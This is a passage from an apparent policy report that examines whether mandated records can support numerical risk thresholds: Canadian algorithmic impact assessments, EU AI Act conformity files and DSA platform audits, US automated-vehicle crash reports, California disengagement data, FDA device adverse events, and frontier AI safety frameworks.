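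Outsiders also can't easily tell whether departments make these updates. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* gives a release date and a modification date for each assessment. The one for recognising proof of vaccination in ArriveCAN, a border app, dates from October 2021 and is listed as modified on 21 November 2024, about two years after Canada stopped requiring proof of vaccination at the border. Two immigration assessments are listed as modified the next day. Officials were probably tidying the portal that week, so a recent modification date is poor evidence of a new assessment.

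Officials have tried to tighten the process. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes changes to ensure that departments publish an assessment before a system launches. The Secretariat's later *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposes that a senior official approve each assessment, that departments send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive, and that the Secretariat publish an overview every year. This could improve coverage, but departments would send the summary before launch, so it would be another forecast.

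### Do assessments change decisions?

Supporters of impact assessments could reply that their main purpose is to make an organisation think before it builds something. On this view, an assessment that led a department to drop a bad project has succeeded even if nobody outside the department reads it. This defence is reasonable and fits Canada's rule that departments start the questionnaire at the beginning of design.

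The evidence that impact assessments shape AI systems is mostly about intentions. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) found that participants expected to use such a template to guide design as well as for compliance, but they may well have been optimistic about their own use of it. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes a pilot in San José, California, that used computer vision to spot potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. The research institute and the city's privacy office were working on an assessment process that would let community groups respond and influence the pilot's scope. This is a more concrete mechanism than a questionnaire because it gives a say to people with a reason to object, but this account, too, describes what the process was meant to do.

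Canada may already hold better evidence of whether assessments change designs. If they do, the answers a department gives at the start should differ from those it gives before launch. But the Secretariat requires departments to publish only the final version, so the public usually can't compare the two. One exception is an apparent earlier version of the Public Services and Procurement Canada assessment, which has 37 mitigation points where the later one has 38, with the same risk score and level. One case proves very little, but the Secretariat could ask departments for all their first versions and compare them with the final ones. Projects that departments abandoned after an assessment would be even stronger evidence, but they never appear on the portal.

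If the defence is right, it also weakens the case for using assessments to set thresholds. To assess a system's dangers honestly, officials must be free to write down worrying answers. If those answers are later used to set a legal limit, departments will have a reason to make them sound less worrying.

### Where the next assessments will come from

The EU AI Act will probably be the largest new source of impact assessments. Chiara and Galli compare its fundamental-rights impact assessment with those EU law already requires for data protection and for large online platforms. Public bodies and some private users, such as banks that score borrowers, will have to assess a high-risk system before first using it and notify a regulator of the results. They must state how often they intend to use the system, which at least provides a forecast of exposure. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk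 systems until December 2027, so few of these assessments are likely to exist before then.

California's privacy regulator now requires risk assessments from businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as those on jobs or loans. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities already under way, and must start sending the regulator summary information by April 2028. The regulator can ask for the full assessments, but the public will not automatically see them.

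Colorado's 2024 AI law is a less likely source of evidence for safety thresholds. As first passed, it required companies that use high-risk systems to complete yearly impact assessments. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before any assessments were due, and industry groups have pressed them to narrow it.

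## Conformity files and platform audits in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will also require a conformity file for high-risk systems, which is a more technical record than an impact assessment. This duty doesn't apply yet, so researchers have no large collection of files to study. The closest evidence comes from medical devices, which already need similar files, and from the yearly audits of large online platforms.

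### What goes into a conformity file

Software that watches for cheating in online exams is one of the systems the Act treats as high-risk. A company that sells it will have to:

1. List the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable.
2. Test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has chosen in advance.
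3. Write the technical documentation listed in Annex IV of the Act. This covers the system's purpose and design, the origin of its training data, human oversight, signed test reports, the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups, and the reasons for choosing those metrics.
4. Check its own file and quality management against the Act's requirements.
5. Sign a declaration of conformity and register the system in an EU database.

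Most companies will do the fourth step themselves. Companies with biometric systems can do so only if they have fully applied the official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and of robustness, which is how well a system copes with errors and unusual inputs. It sets neither a minimum nor a common metric, and the choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Suppose 200 of 10,000 students cheat. Product A never flags anyone, so it is right about the 9,800 honest students and its accuracy is 98%. Product B catches 180 of the 200 cheats but wrongly flags 490 honest students, so its accuracy is 94.9%. A legal minimum of 95% accuracy would allow product A and ban product B. Measured by the share of cheats caught, however, product B scores 90% and product A scores 0%, so product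 B's seller would presumably prefer to report that metric.

Each company has to choose its thresholds before testing, so a regulator that collected a hundred conformity files for exam software could still learn which error rates the industry considers acceptable, though not whether students should have to accept them.

### Who can read the file

The public will see the database entry, which includes the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the declaration of conformity and usually the instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it, so some performance figures should become public. Entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control go in a restricted part of the database.

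Besides the file, authorities can request the training and test data and, if other checks prove insufficient, the source code. The company has to keep the file for ten years but doesn't submit it automatically, so regulators will hold only the files they ask for. If they mostly ask about products they already suspect, their collection will make the market look worse than it is.

### Missing standards and postponed duties

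Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that a company which follows them gets a legal presumption that its system conforms. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC agreed in May 2023 to produce the standards by April 2025. According to a Council of the EU timeline, the deadline was later moved to August 2026. To save time, the two bodies decided to skip the final formal vote on drafts that do well in consultation. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary.

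A quality management standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company organises its work, so it won't specify how to measure accuracy. The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft open for comment in May. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists both that standard and a framework for trustworthy AI as under development.

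Legislators postponed the duties partly because companies had little to work from. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
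| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The conformity files don't exist yet, so no one can calculate a compliance rate, but some of the files' limits are already clear from the rules. The AI Act largely exempts systems that are on sale before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so the first files will leave out many systems in use. Annex IV requires a plan for monitoring the system after sale, but not the number of people it assesses, so the file alone won't show how many people are exposed.

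Like New York's hiring audits, the files describe how a product performs its intended task, so they won't show what a frontier model can help people do. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

### What makers of medical AI disclose

Medical AI shows that a conformity regime can operate for years and still give outsiders little information. Makers of medical devices already compile technical files, and for riskier devices an outside body reviews these files before the product gets its CE mark, the label that permits sale.

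*A trustworthy AI reality-check* surveyed the public information on radiology AI products in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk class. Most had no public information about how the maker collected the training data or which patients the data covered. Four had no published validation results. A hospital therefore often can't tell whether a product was tested on patients like its own.

*Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* found 26 products for analysing images of stained tissue. Of these, 24 had reached the market under an older law that let makers certify such products without outside review. Fewer than half had a peer-reviewed publication on clinical validation, and the researchers couldn't find every product or maker in public databases. A newer law is phasing out self-certification for most diagnostic products of this kind by requiring outside review.

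Neither study examined the confidential files. A maker might have excellent validation data that it never published, so these findings are evidence of poor disclosure, not of poor testing. Disclosure is poor partly because the EU's device database requires a public account of safety and performance only for certain devices, as *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* points out. A regulator with access to the files could learn much more, but outside researchers couldn't check its conclusions.

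### How platform audits work

The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes more material public. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these services must assess their "systemic risks", which include illegal content, threats to fundamental rights, effects on elections, and harm to public health and minors. They must then reduce those risks and pay an independent auditor to check whether they complied with the law.

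For each duty, the auditor gives one of these opinions:

- Positive means that the platform complied.
- Positive with comments means that it complied but the auditor suggests improvements.
- Negative means that it did not comply.

Auditors can also decline to give an opinion if they lack evidence. A platform that receives anything other than a positive opinion has a month to explain how it will respond. It later publishes the risk assessment, the audit and its response. It can redact sensitive information from the public versions, but the Commission gets the full versions.

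Coverage is much better than in New York because the Commission designates each platform by name, which makes a missing audit easy to notice. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 platforms in the second round and names two others, Temu and XNXX, that had published nothing by December 2025.

The results are harder to interpret. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, lists the conclusions of the first 19 audits, and KPMG gives percentages for the same round. Without the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, the figures are:

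| Opinion | First round, calculated from Zornetta | First round, KPMG | Second round, KPMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89% | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 8% | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 3% | 11% | 6% |

KPMG describes the fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% as steady improvement, but its count for the first round differs from Zornetta's by more than that. In Zornetta's table, 11 platforms have no negative conclusions, whereas KPMG says only Wikipedia had none. Some auditors used extra categories for problems a platform had fixed during the year, and the two analyses may have sorted these differently. Another of Zornetta's tables gives the retailer Zalando no negative conclusions, while a different one gives it at least one. KPMG also audits some of these platforms, so it isn't a neutral observer.

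The overall opinions are even less useful for comparing platforms, because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. In the second round, 19 of 23 platforms got a negative overall opinion. X was one of them, even though it had no negative conclusion on any single duty. Its auditor based the overall opinion on the number of open Commission investigations. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

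### Benchmarks and disagreements between auditors

The Commission set no standard benchmarks for the audits, so that auditors could adapt their methods to each platform. Platforms often supply the benchmarks instead. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that the accounting firm EY agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and then audited Facebook against Meta's own definitions. For example, the law requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a timely way, and Facebook defines "timely" as within 72 hours. *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes*, a review by Deloitte, another of the auditors, also found that differing interpretations led to significant variation in some benchmarks.

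Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors tested the same duties on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One duty is to let users change how the platform recommends content:

| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor checked |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Whether recommendations changed after a user changed the settings |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Whether the settings were available and easy to reach |
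| TikTok | KPMG | Whether the settings worked throughout the year, for which it lacked sufficient evidence |

KPMG, TikTok's auditor, applied the most demanding test and reached the least favourable result. That result may reflect the stricter test rather than worse controls at TikTok, which a reader comparing only the opinions could miss. Testing also varied within a single firm, as EY tested YouTube and Meta differently.

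The law also bans ads based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated "with reasonable accuracy" how the platform separates minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure. Meta's auditors accepted the age that users state. Solarova and colleagues could read only the public reports, so the missing figure may be in a confidential annex.

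The auditors were most reluctant to judge the algorithms themselves. In its report on YouTube, EY says it gives no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. This seriously limits the audits' value as evidence about AI, though by admitting the limits of their work the auditors at least avoid creating false confidence.

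Auditors also disagreed about whether to assess duties that the Commission was investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 such duties for Facebook, because the Commission might hold contrary evidence. FTI Consulting, which audited X, assessed them and found that X had failed to manage systemic risks properly. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X rejected the recommendations and hired a new auditor, BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. If other auditors follow BDO, they will publish no opinion on many of the duties most likely to have been broken.

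FTI was not always stricter. Zornetta notes that FTI found X compliant with the duty to send its moderation decisions to a public EU database. X had reported 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms, but the database contained no decisions that X had marked as automated.

### Which measurements are usable

Some of the best figures come from the platforms' own risk assessments. In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) single out Snapchat, which takes daily random samples to estimate how much of its content breaks the law or its own rules. YouTube also uses random samples to calculate its "Violative Video Rate", an estimate of how much rule-breaking content its systems miss. A rate from a random sample accounts for the amount of content on the platform, unlike a count of deleted posts.

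Snapchat reports a margin of error of 5% for its estimate of the share of posts that break its rules. If that means five percentage points, the estimate could barely distinguish a share of 1% from one of 5%. YouTube doesn't disclose the sample size behind its estimate. Each platform also applies its own rules, so it could lower its reported share by permitting more content.

The audits rely on much smaller samples. For a process with more than 250 cases, EY gives 25 as an example of a sufficient sample, and it tests at least 15 more if it finds a failure. This may be enough to catch a process that often fails, but it is too few to measure a failure rate well. If 5% of cases fail, a random sample of 25 will contain no failures 28% of the time. A sample with no failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 11%.

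However, auditors found errors in the platforms' figures. Zalando's auditor applied the company's own method to its internal data and got numbers that differed from the published ones. Booking.com had misreported how many government orders it received about illegal products. These checks are more informative than most of the audit opinions because they show that published figures can be wrong even when the law requires platforms to report them.

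Solarova and colleagues propose testing platforms from the outside with simulated users. To check for profiling of minors, for example, they would create accounts that differ only in age, use each for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and compare the ads. The same test could run on every platform. But they would infer profiling unless minors saw significantly fewer personalised ads than adults, so a small test could easily miss a real difference and wrongly indicate profiling. They also acknowledge that simulated users behave artificially and that such audits have been hard to replicate.

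### Supervision and threshold setting

Regulators are more positive about the audits than most of these researchers. A Commission official told MLex that auditors had carried out the first round "diligently", that it was largely a success, and that many companies were already correcting problems themselves. The audits exist to support the Commission's supervision, and the Commission judges the evidence case by case. An unusual metric or a missing number is a smaller problem for supervision, because officials can ask the platform for more. KPMG counts 58 formal requests for information, 15 of which led to investigations. Two of those investigations ended in binding commitments and one in a fine.

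This is a reasonable defence of the audits as a tool of supervision, but setting a threshold requires the same measurement from many companies. The Commission can make Zalando correct its figures using information about Zalando alone, whereas capping the error rate of content moderation would require comparable error rates from every platform. The DSA already requires platforms to publish accuracy figures for moderation in each EU language, but in the first round Meta, Snapchat and YouTube didn't break theirs down by language, Booking.com omitted five languages, and Amazon reported by store.

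The reports can still help regulators decide which risks need rules. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators searched them for the most prominent and recurrent risks. The reports could also help regulators set deadlines. YouTube's audit found that the platform sent 14% of its moderation decisions to the EU database later than its own four-day target. A regulator considering a four-day limit would know roughly how far YouTube had to improve. With the same figure from every platform, the regulator could estimate how many would miss a limit of two, four or seven days, but not how much harm each extra day causes.

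The Commission could collect such figures without a new law, because it wrote the audit rules in a delegated regulation that it can revise by a simpler procedure. It could require every auditor to report response times in the same format and to check a random sample of posts. A sample of 10,000 would measure a violation rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. Response times would probably be easier to start with, since platforms can measure how long a decision took without agreeing on what counts as a violation.

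## Incident reports on vehicles and medical devices

Incident reports come closer than audits or assessments to providing the evidence needed to set a risk threshold, because they describe failures that happened in real use. They can show how severe those failures were, but to estimate how likely failures are, a regulator also needs to know how much the vehicles or devices were used.

A reporting law has to specify which events count, who must report them and how soon, what the report must contain, and who can read it. The US rule on crashes of automated vehicles covers most of these points fairly well, so it is the best existing test of whether mandated incident data can support a numerical limit.

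### Counts, rates and the rule of three

An incident rate is

incidents ÷ exposure

Ten reports in a million uses is a rate of 10 per million. Five reports in 100,000 uses is 50 per million, so the product with half as many reports fails five times as often.

A record with no incidents still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. By what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n for a product that has gone through n independent uses without a failure. A product that fails with probability p on each use gets through n uses without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This is about 5% when np = 3, so any failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one incident more than 95% of the time.

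Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes three million uses without a failure. If one failure occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million uses. Showing that an aircraft meets the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or 60 years for a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year. Aircraft makers can't wait that long for enough flight data, so they have to rely partly on engineering analysis.

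### What companies must report about automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, has required reports of crashes involving driving automation since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which apply to named manufacturers and operators, currently 106. They must report crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

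The order treats automated driving systems, such as Waymo's robotaxis, more strictly than "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, where a human must keep watching the road:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
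| Tow-away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The reporting period starts when the company has notice of the crash. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

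Each report gives the vehicle's make and model, the road conditions, what the vehicle hit, its movement before the crash, the worst injury, whether airbags deployed and a written narrative. NHTSA publishes the reports in a spreadsheet that it updates monthly, so anyone can analyse individual crashes, which is impossible with the yearly summaries that California will publish under SB 53. NHTSA withholds personal information, and companies can ask it to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative.

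### The 2025 changes

NHTSA rewrote the order in April 2025, effective 16 June. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency's own follow-up often took several days to begin anyway. NHTSA also added the $1,000 damage threshold, dropped tow-aways as a trigger for Level 2 systems, and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. It estimates that the changes cut the paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

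Most of these changes should make the data easier to use, but one ended the requirement that companies file a report every month even if they had no crashes. Now an outsider who sees no reports from a company can't tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them, which is the same null compliance problem as in New York.

The damage threshold also makes trends harder to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 incidents involving automated driving in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimates that the vehicles drove about 57 million and 187 million miles in those years. The count nearly doubled, while the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. Some of that fall may just reflect the narrower reporting rule, which applied to the second half of 2025. The mileage figures are also rough, because they rely on interpolation between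 occasional company announcements and a guess at Waymo's market share.

### Duplicates, gaps and inconsistent answers

The raw files need a lot of cleaning. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 incidents. Some records were updates, and others came from two companies reporting the same crash, as when General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both filed. About a quarter of the 977 incidents were not crashes, did not happen on a public road, or happened while a human was driving.

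Companies also record the operator of a driverless car differently. Waymo enters "None", whereas Cruise entered a remote operator (Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). An analyst who counted only "None" as driverless would find 456 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, all but one of them Waymo's.

Even an apparently objective field, such as whether a vehicle was towed, can mislead. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Operators often tow a car because it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. A regulator that used tows to identify serious crashes would partly be measuring how companies recover their cars.

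The narratives are less reliable than the coded fields. Jang used an AI model to classify the narratives and compared the results with the coded answers. Of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, at least 20 had narratives that didn't mention it. In 26 crashes, the coded contact points indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model classified only 7 of the narratives that way. Jang attributes this to the model picking up the framing of the operators, who write the narratives.

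Companies fail to report some crashes because they don't know about them. This mostly affects Level 2 systems, which run in privately owned cars. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other from federal investigators after a month. Ford collected data from its cars but hadn't designed the system to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to look for crashes wherever they have the technical means. At present, a company that monitors its cars closely may report more crashes than a less attentive competitor with the same safety record.

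### How researchers turned the reports into rates

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive. NHTSA warns that a company with more crashes may simply have driven many more miles. Waymo, however, publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

In Waymo's own studies, Kusano and colleagues combined these miles with the mandated reports. According to Jang, their 2024 study covered 7.1 million miles and found that, per mile, Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers. A 2025 study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

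The main difficulty is that people leave many crashes unreported, including about a third of those with injuries, while robotaxi companies had to report even scrapes. Kusano and colleagues dealt with this by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures. Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the robotaxi figures. They read all the narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company logo. They judged that 22% of the remaining 736 crashes definitely or possibly met that standard. For Waymo's driverless cars and for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways, they got these rates:

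| Crashes per million miles | Waymo (50 million miles) | Human drivers (222 billion miles) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0.02 | Too few miles to compare |

The overall result looks solid because two methods with different assumptions both showed a large reduction, and one of them came from researchers outside the company. The injury figure is probably more favorable to the technology, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside to hurt. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was about 3% higher than the human rate, but that was based on two crashes.

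The data are too limited to show whether Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. No fatal crashes in 50 million miles gives an upper bound of 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. A fleet with the human rate would have about a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Showing that Waymo's rate was below the human one would have taken about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so the question is becoming answerable for Waymo.

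### What still depends on voluntary data

The federal reports support these rates only because Waymo published its mileage, and they mostly still can't support such rates for its competitors. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 possibly police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars and 64 of Waymo's, but couldn't say which company crashed more often. As with New York's hiring audits, the companies with the worst results have the least reason to publish, so a comparison of human and robot drivers based on companies that volunteer their data may not apply to the rest of the industry.

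State regulators can collect mileage data. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, calculated crash rates for Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco from the miles each company had reported to California's utilities commission. But the data covered only about one million driverless miles for Waymo and about three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

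Jang instead compared the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for automated vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. A regulator could use this comparison to decide which situations to test, but not to judge whether a company is safe, because the shares would stay the same if every type of crash became ten times as common.

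Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require mileage by month, location and type of operation, identify one main record per crash, and use the same injury and crash codes as its other databases. NHTSA considered similar requests in 2026 and declined to change the order. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects and says it isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can ask for a company's mileage when it investigates. It also declined to require near-miss reports, because of the burden, or outside verification, partly because that would delay the reports.

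This is a reasonable position for an agency looking for defects, since a single strange crash can justify an investigation whatever the mileage. It fits less well with NHTSA's other plans. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule on how to assess automated driving, with metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes". Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is also developing requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road. Any limit stated per mile would need the mileage data that NHTSA has just declined to collect routinely. Reporting mileage would seem to take little work compared with the crash reports, which NHTSA expects to number about 5,425 a year for automated driving systems, at two hours each. NHTSA could still add mileage when it turns the order into a permanent regulation,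 as it plans to do.

### California's disengagement reports

California had the opposite problem. Companies testing automated cars there had to report their miles and every "disengagement", meaning each time the system switched off or the test driver took over. Although the number of disengagements per mile looks comparable between companies, it can't be used to compare them.

Two companies with identical software can report very different takeover rates. If one tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, they might do so 100 times in 100,000 miles. If the other tells them to wait until a collision looks likely, they might take over 10 times over the same distance. The second company would appear ten times better, although its testing is arguably more dangerous. A company can also improve its figure by testing on easy roads.

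The state came to a similar view of the data. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* cites overreporting of "routine, non-safety deactivations". The reports also left out cars running under a deployment permit, which follows testing, so they didn't cover a company's most mature vehicles.

Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* dates the new rules to 28 April 2026. They replace disengagements with a narrower reportable event, a system failure that affects driving. According to Inside Global Tech, companies must also report collisions, stranded vehicles, traffic violations and miles travelled, depending on their permit. Since July, police have also been able to issue a notice when they see an automated car break a traffic law, which is useful because the company doesn't decide whether the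 event gets recorded. Companies still have to judge whether a takeover followed a real system failure, so that count could have a milder version of the problem with disengagement counts. The collision and mileage figures look more promising for comparing companies.

### Adverse events and AI medical devices

Medical devices have a much older reporting system. US manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their products, generally within 30 days. Hospitals must also report some incidents, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, which doesn't record how often each device is used.

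*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined how well this system works for AI. The FDA had authorised 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, and few of them seem to generate reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at every AI device cleared up to July 2023 and found reported adverse events for only 5.2%.

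That is a lower share than for comparable devices without AI, but it is weak evidence that AI devices are safer. A device may have no reports because it works well, because few hospitals use it or because nobody notices its mistakes. The same study found that companies had recalled 5.8% of the devices, which is more than the share with reports. At least some recalled devices therefore had no adverse event in the database, so someone must have found their problems another way.

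The forms are also poorly suited to AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted the reports up to August 2024 into the 27 top-level problem categories that regulators use internationally. One category covers all software, including AI, so at that level a program that freezes is classified the same way as a model that performs badly on darker skin.

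Finer categories would help only partly, because some AI failures are changes in an error rate rather than single events. Suppose a program reads 10,000 scans, 50 of which show cancer, and normally misses 5 of those 50. The hospital then buys a new scanner that produces slightly different images, and the program misses 10 out of 50. Each miss looks like an error doctors already expected, so no one can tell which five are extra, and a report about one patient can't show that the rate has doubled. To detect the increase, the hospital would have to check a sample of scans against later diagnoses, both before and after the scanner changed.

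### From small failures to rare catastrophes

The crash reports became usable mainly because their most important triggers, such as an airbag deployment or a trip to hospital, leave companies little room for judgement. It also helped that NHTSA named the companies that had to report, could fine them, and published each crash separately, which let researchers find duplicates and apply their own definitions. Researchers still needed mileage data from Waymo and police records of human drivers' crashes to conclude much about safety.

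With those two additions, common crashes are quick to measure. A new robotaxi company could show that its police-reportable crash rate was below the human average by driving about 740,000 miles without such a crash. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take over 180 times as many miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) similarly reports that 6.1 million miles of supervised driving were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions.

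Waymo's fatal crash rate can't be reliably estimated from its reported crashes, because its cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. They ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often. Human drivers in the IIHS study had one fatal crash for every 184 reported crashes. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 64 crashes gives about 0.35 expected fatal crashes in 50 million miles, a third of the human rate, but this assumes the same mix of crashes.

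The rule of three also assumes that uses are independent and that the product doesn't change. One faulty update can cause failures across a whole fleet at once, and miles driven with last year's software are weaker evidence about this year's. A long safe record is therefore less reassuring for software than the rule implies.

This matters more for frontier models, whose developers must now report incidents too. For a biological weapons threshold, the relevant exposure is the number of serious attempts to make such a weapon with the model's help, and a billion ordinary conversations may contain none. Even if investigators somehow knew of 1,000 such attempts, all of them failures, the upper bound on the chance of success would be 0.3% per attempt. In the earlier worked example, an attacker without AI succeeded one time in 1,000, so this record couldn't rule out that the model had nearly tripled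 that chance. At 100 attempts a year, collecting the record would take ten years.

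## Safety frameworks and model reports from frontier developers

Most evidence about frontier models comes from tests and argument, because nobody can count serious attempts to build a weapon with a model's help the way NHTSA counts crashes. Several laws now require developers to publish some of this evidence in safety frameworks and model reports. These documents come closer than any other mandated record to providing the evidence needed to set a capability threshold, because they cover frontier models and deal directly with dangerous capabilities. Their main weakness is that the developer usually writes the threshold, chooses the test and reports the result.

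### What developers must publish or file

The main document under SB 53 is the safety framework, in which a large frontier developer explains how it defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it uses and who makes the decisions. The company must publish the framework, follow it and review it every year. It also publishes a risk summary in a transparency report with each new model and sends the state a confidential summary of risks from internal use.

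The company may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require a published framework, a risk assessment and safeguards.

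| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Framework, report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use | Framework and risk assessment | Framework and risk assessment | Framework and report on each model |
| Recipient | The public, but internal-use summaries go only to the state | The public | The public | EU AI Office, with a public summary |
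| Outside checking | Optional, but the developer must disclose it | Optional, but the developer must disclose it | Required | Required, with two exceptions |
| Start | January 2026 | Signed December 2025, due to start January 2027 | Approved by June 2026 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The rules differ most on whether developers must hire an outside evaluator. According to CSIS, California's legislators added this requirement in July 2025 but dropped it from the final text. New York's legislators removed a similar requirement after fierce opposition, while Illinois kept one. Under the EU code, a company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts. The second exception could matter a lot as long as few organisations can do this work.

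The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that sells in both markets can write one framework for both, as OpenAI did in May 2026.

### How developers word the same threshold

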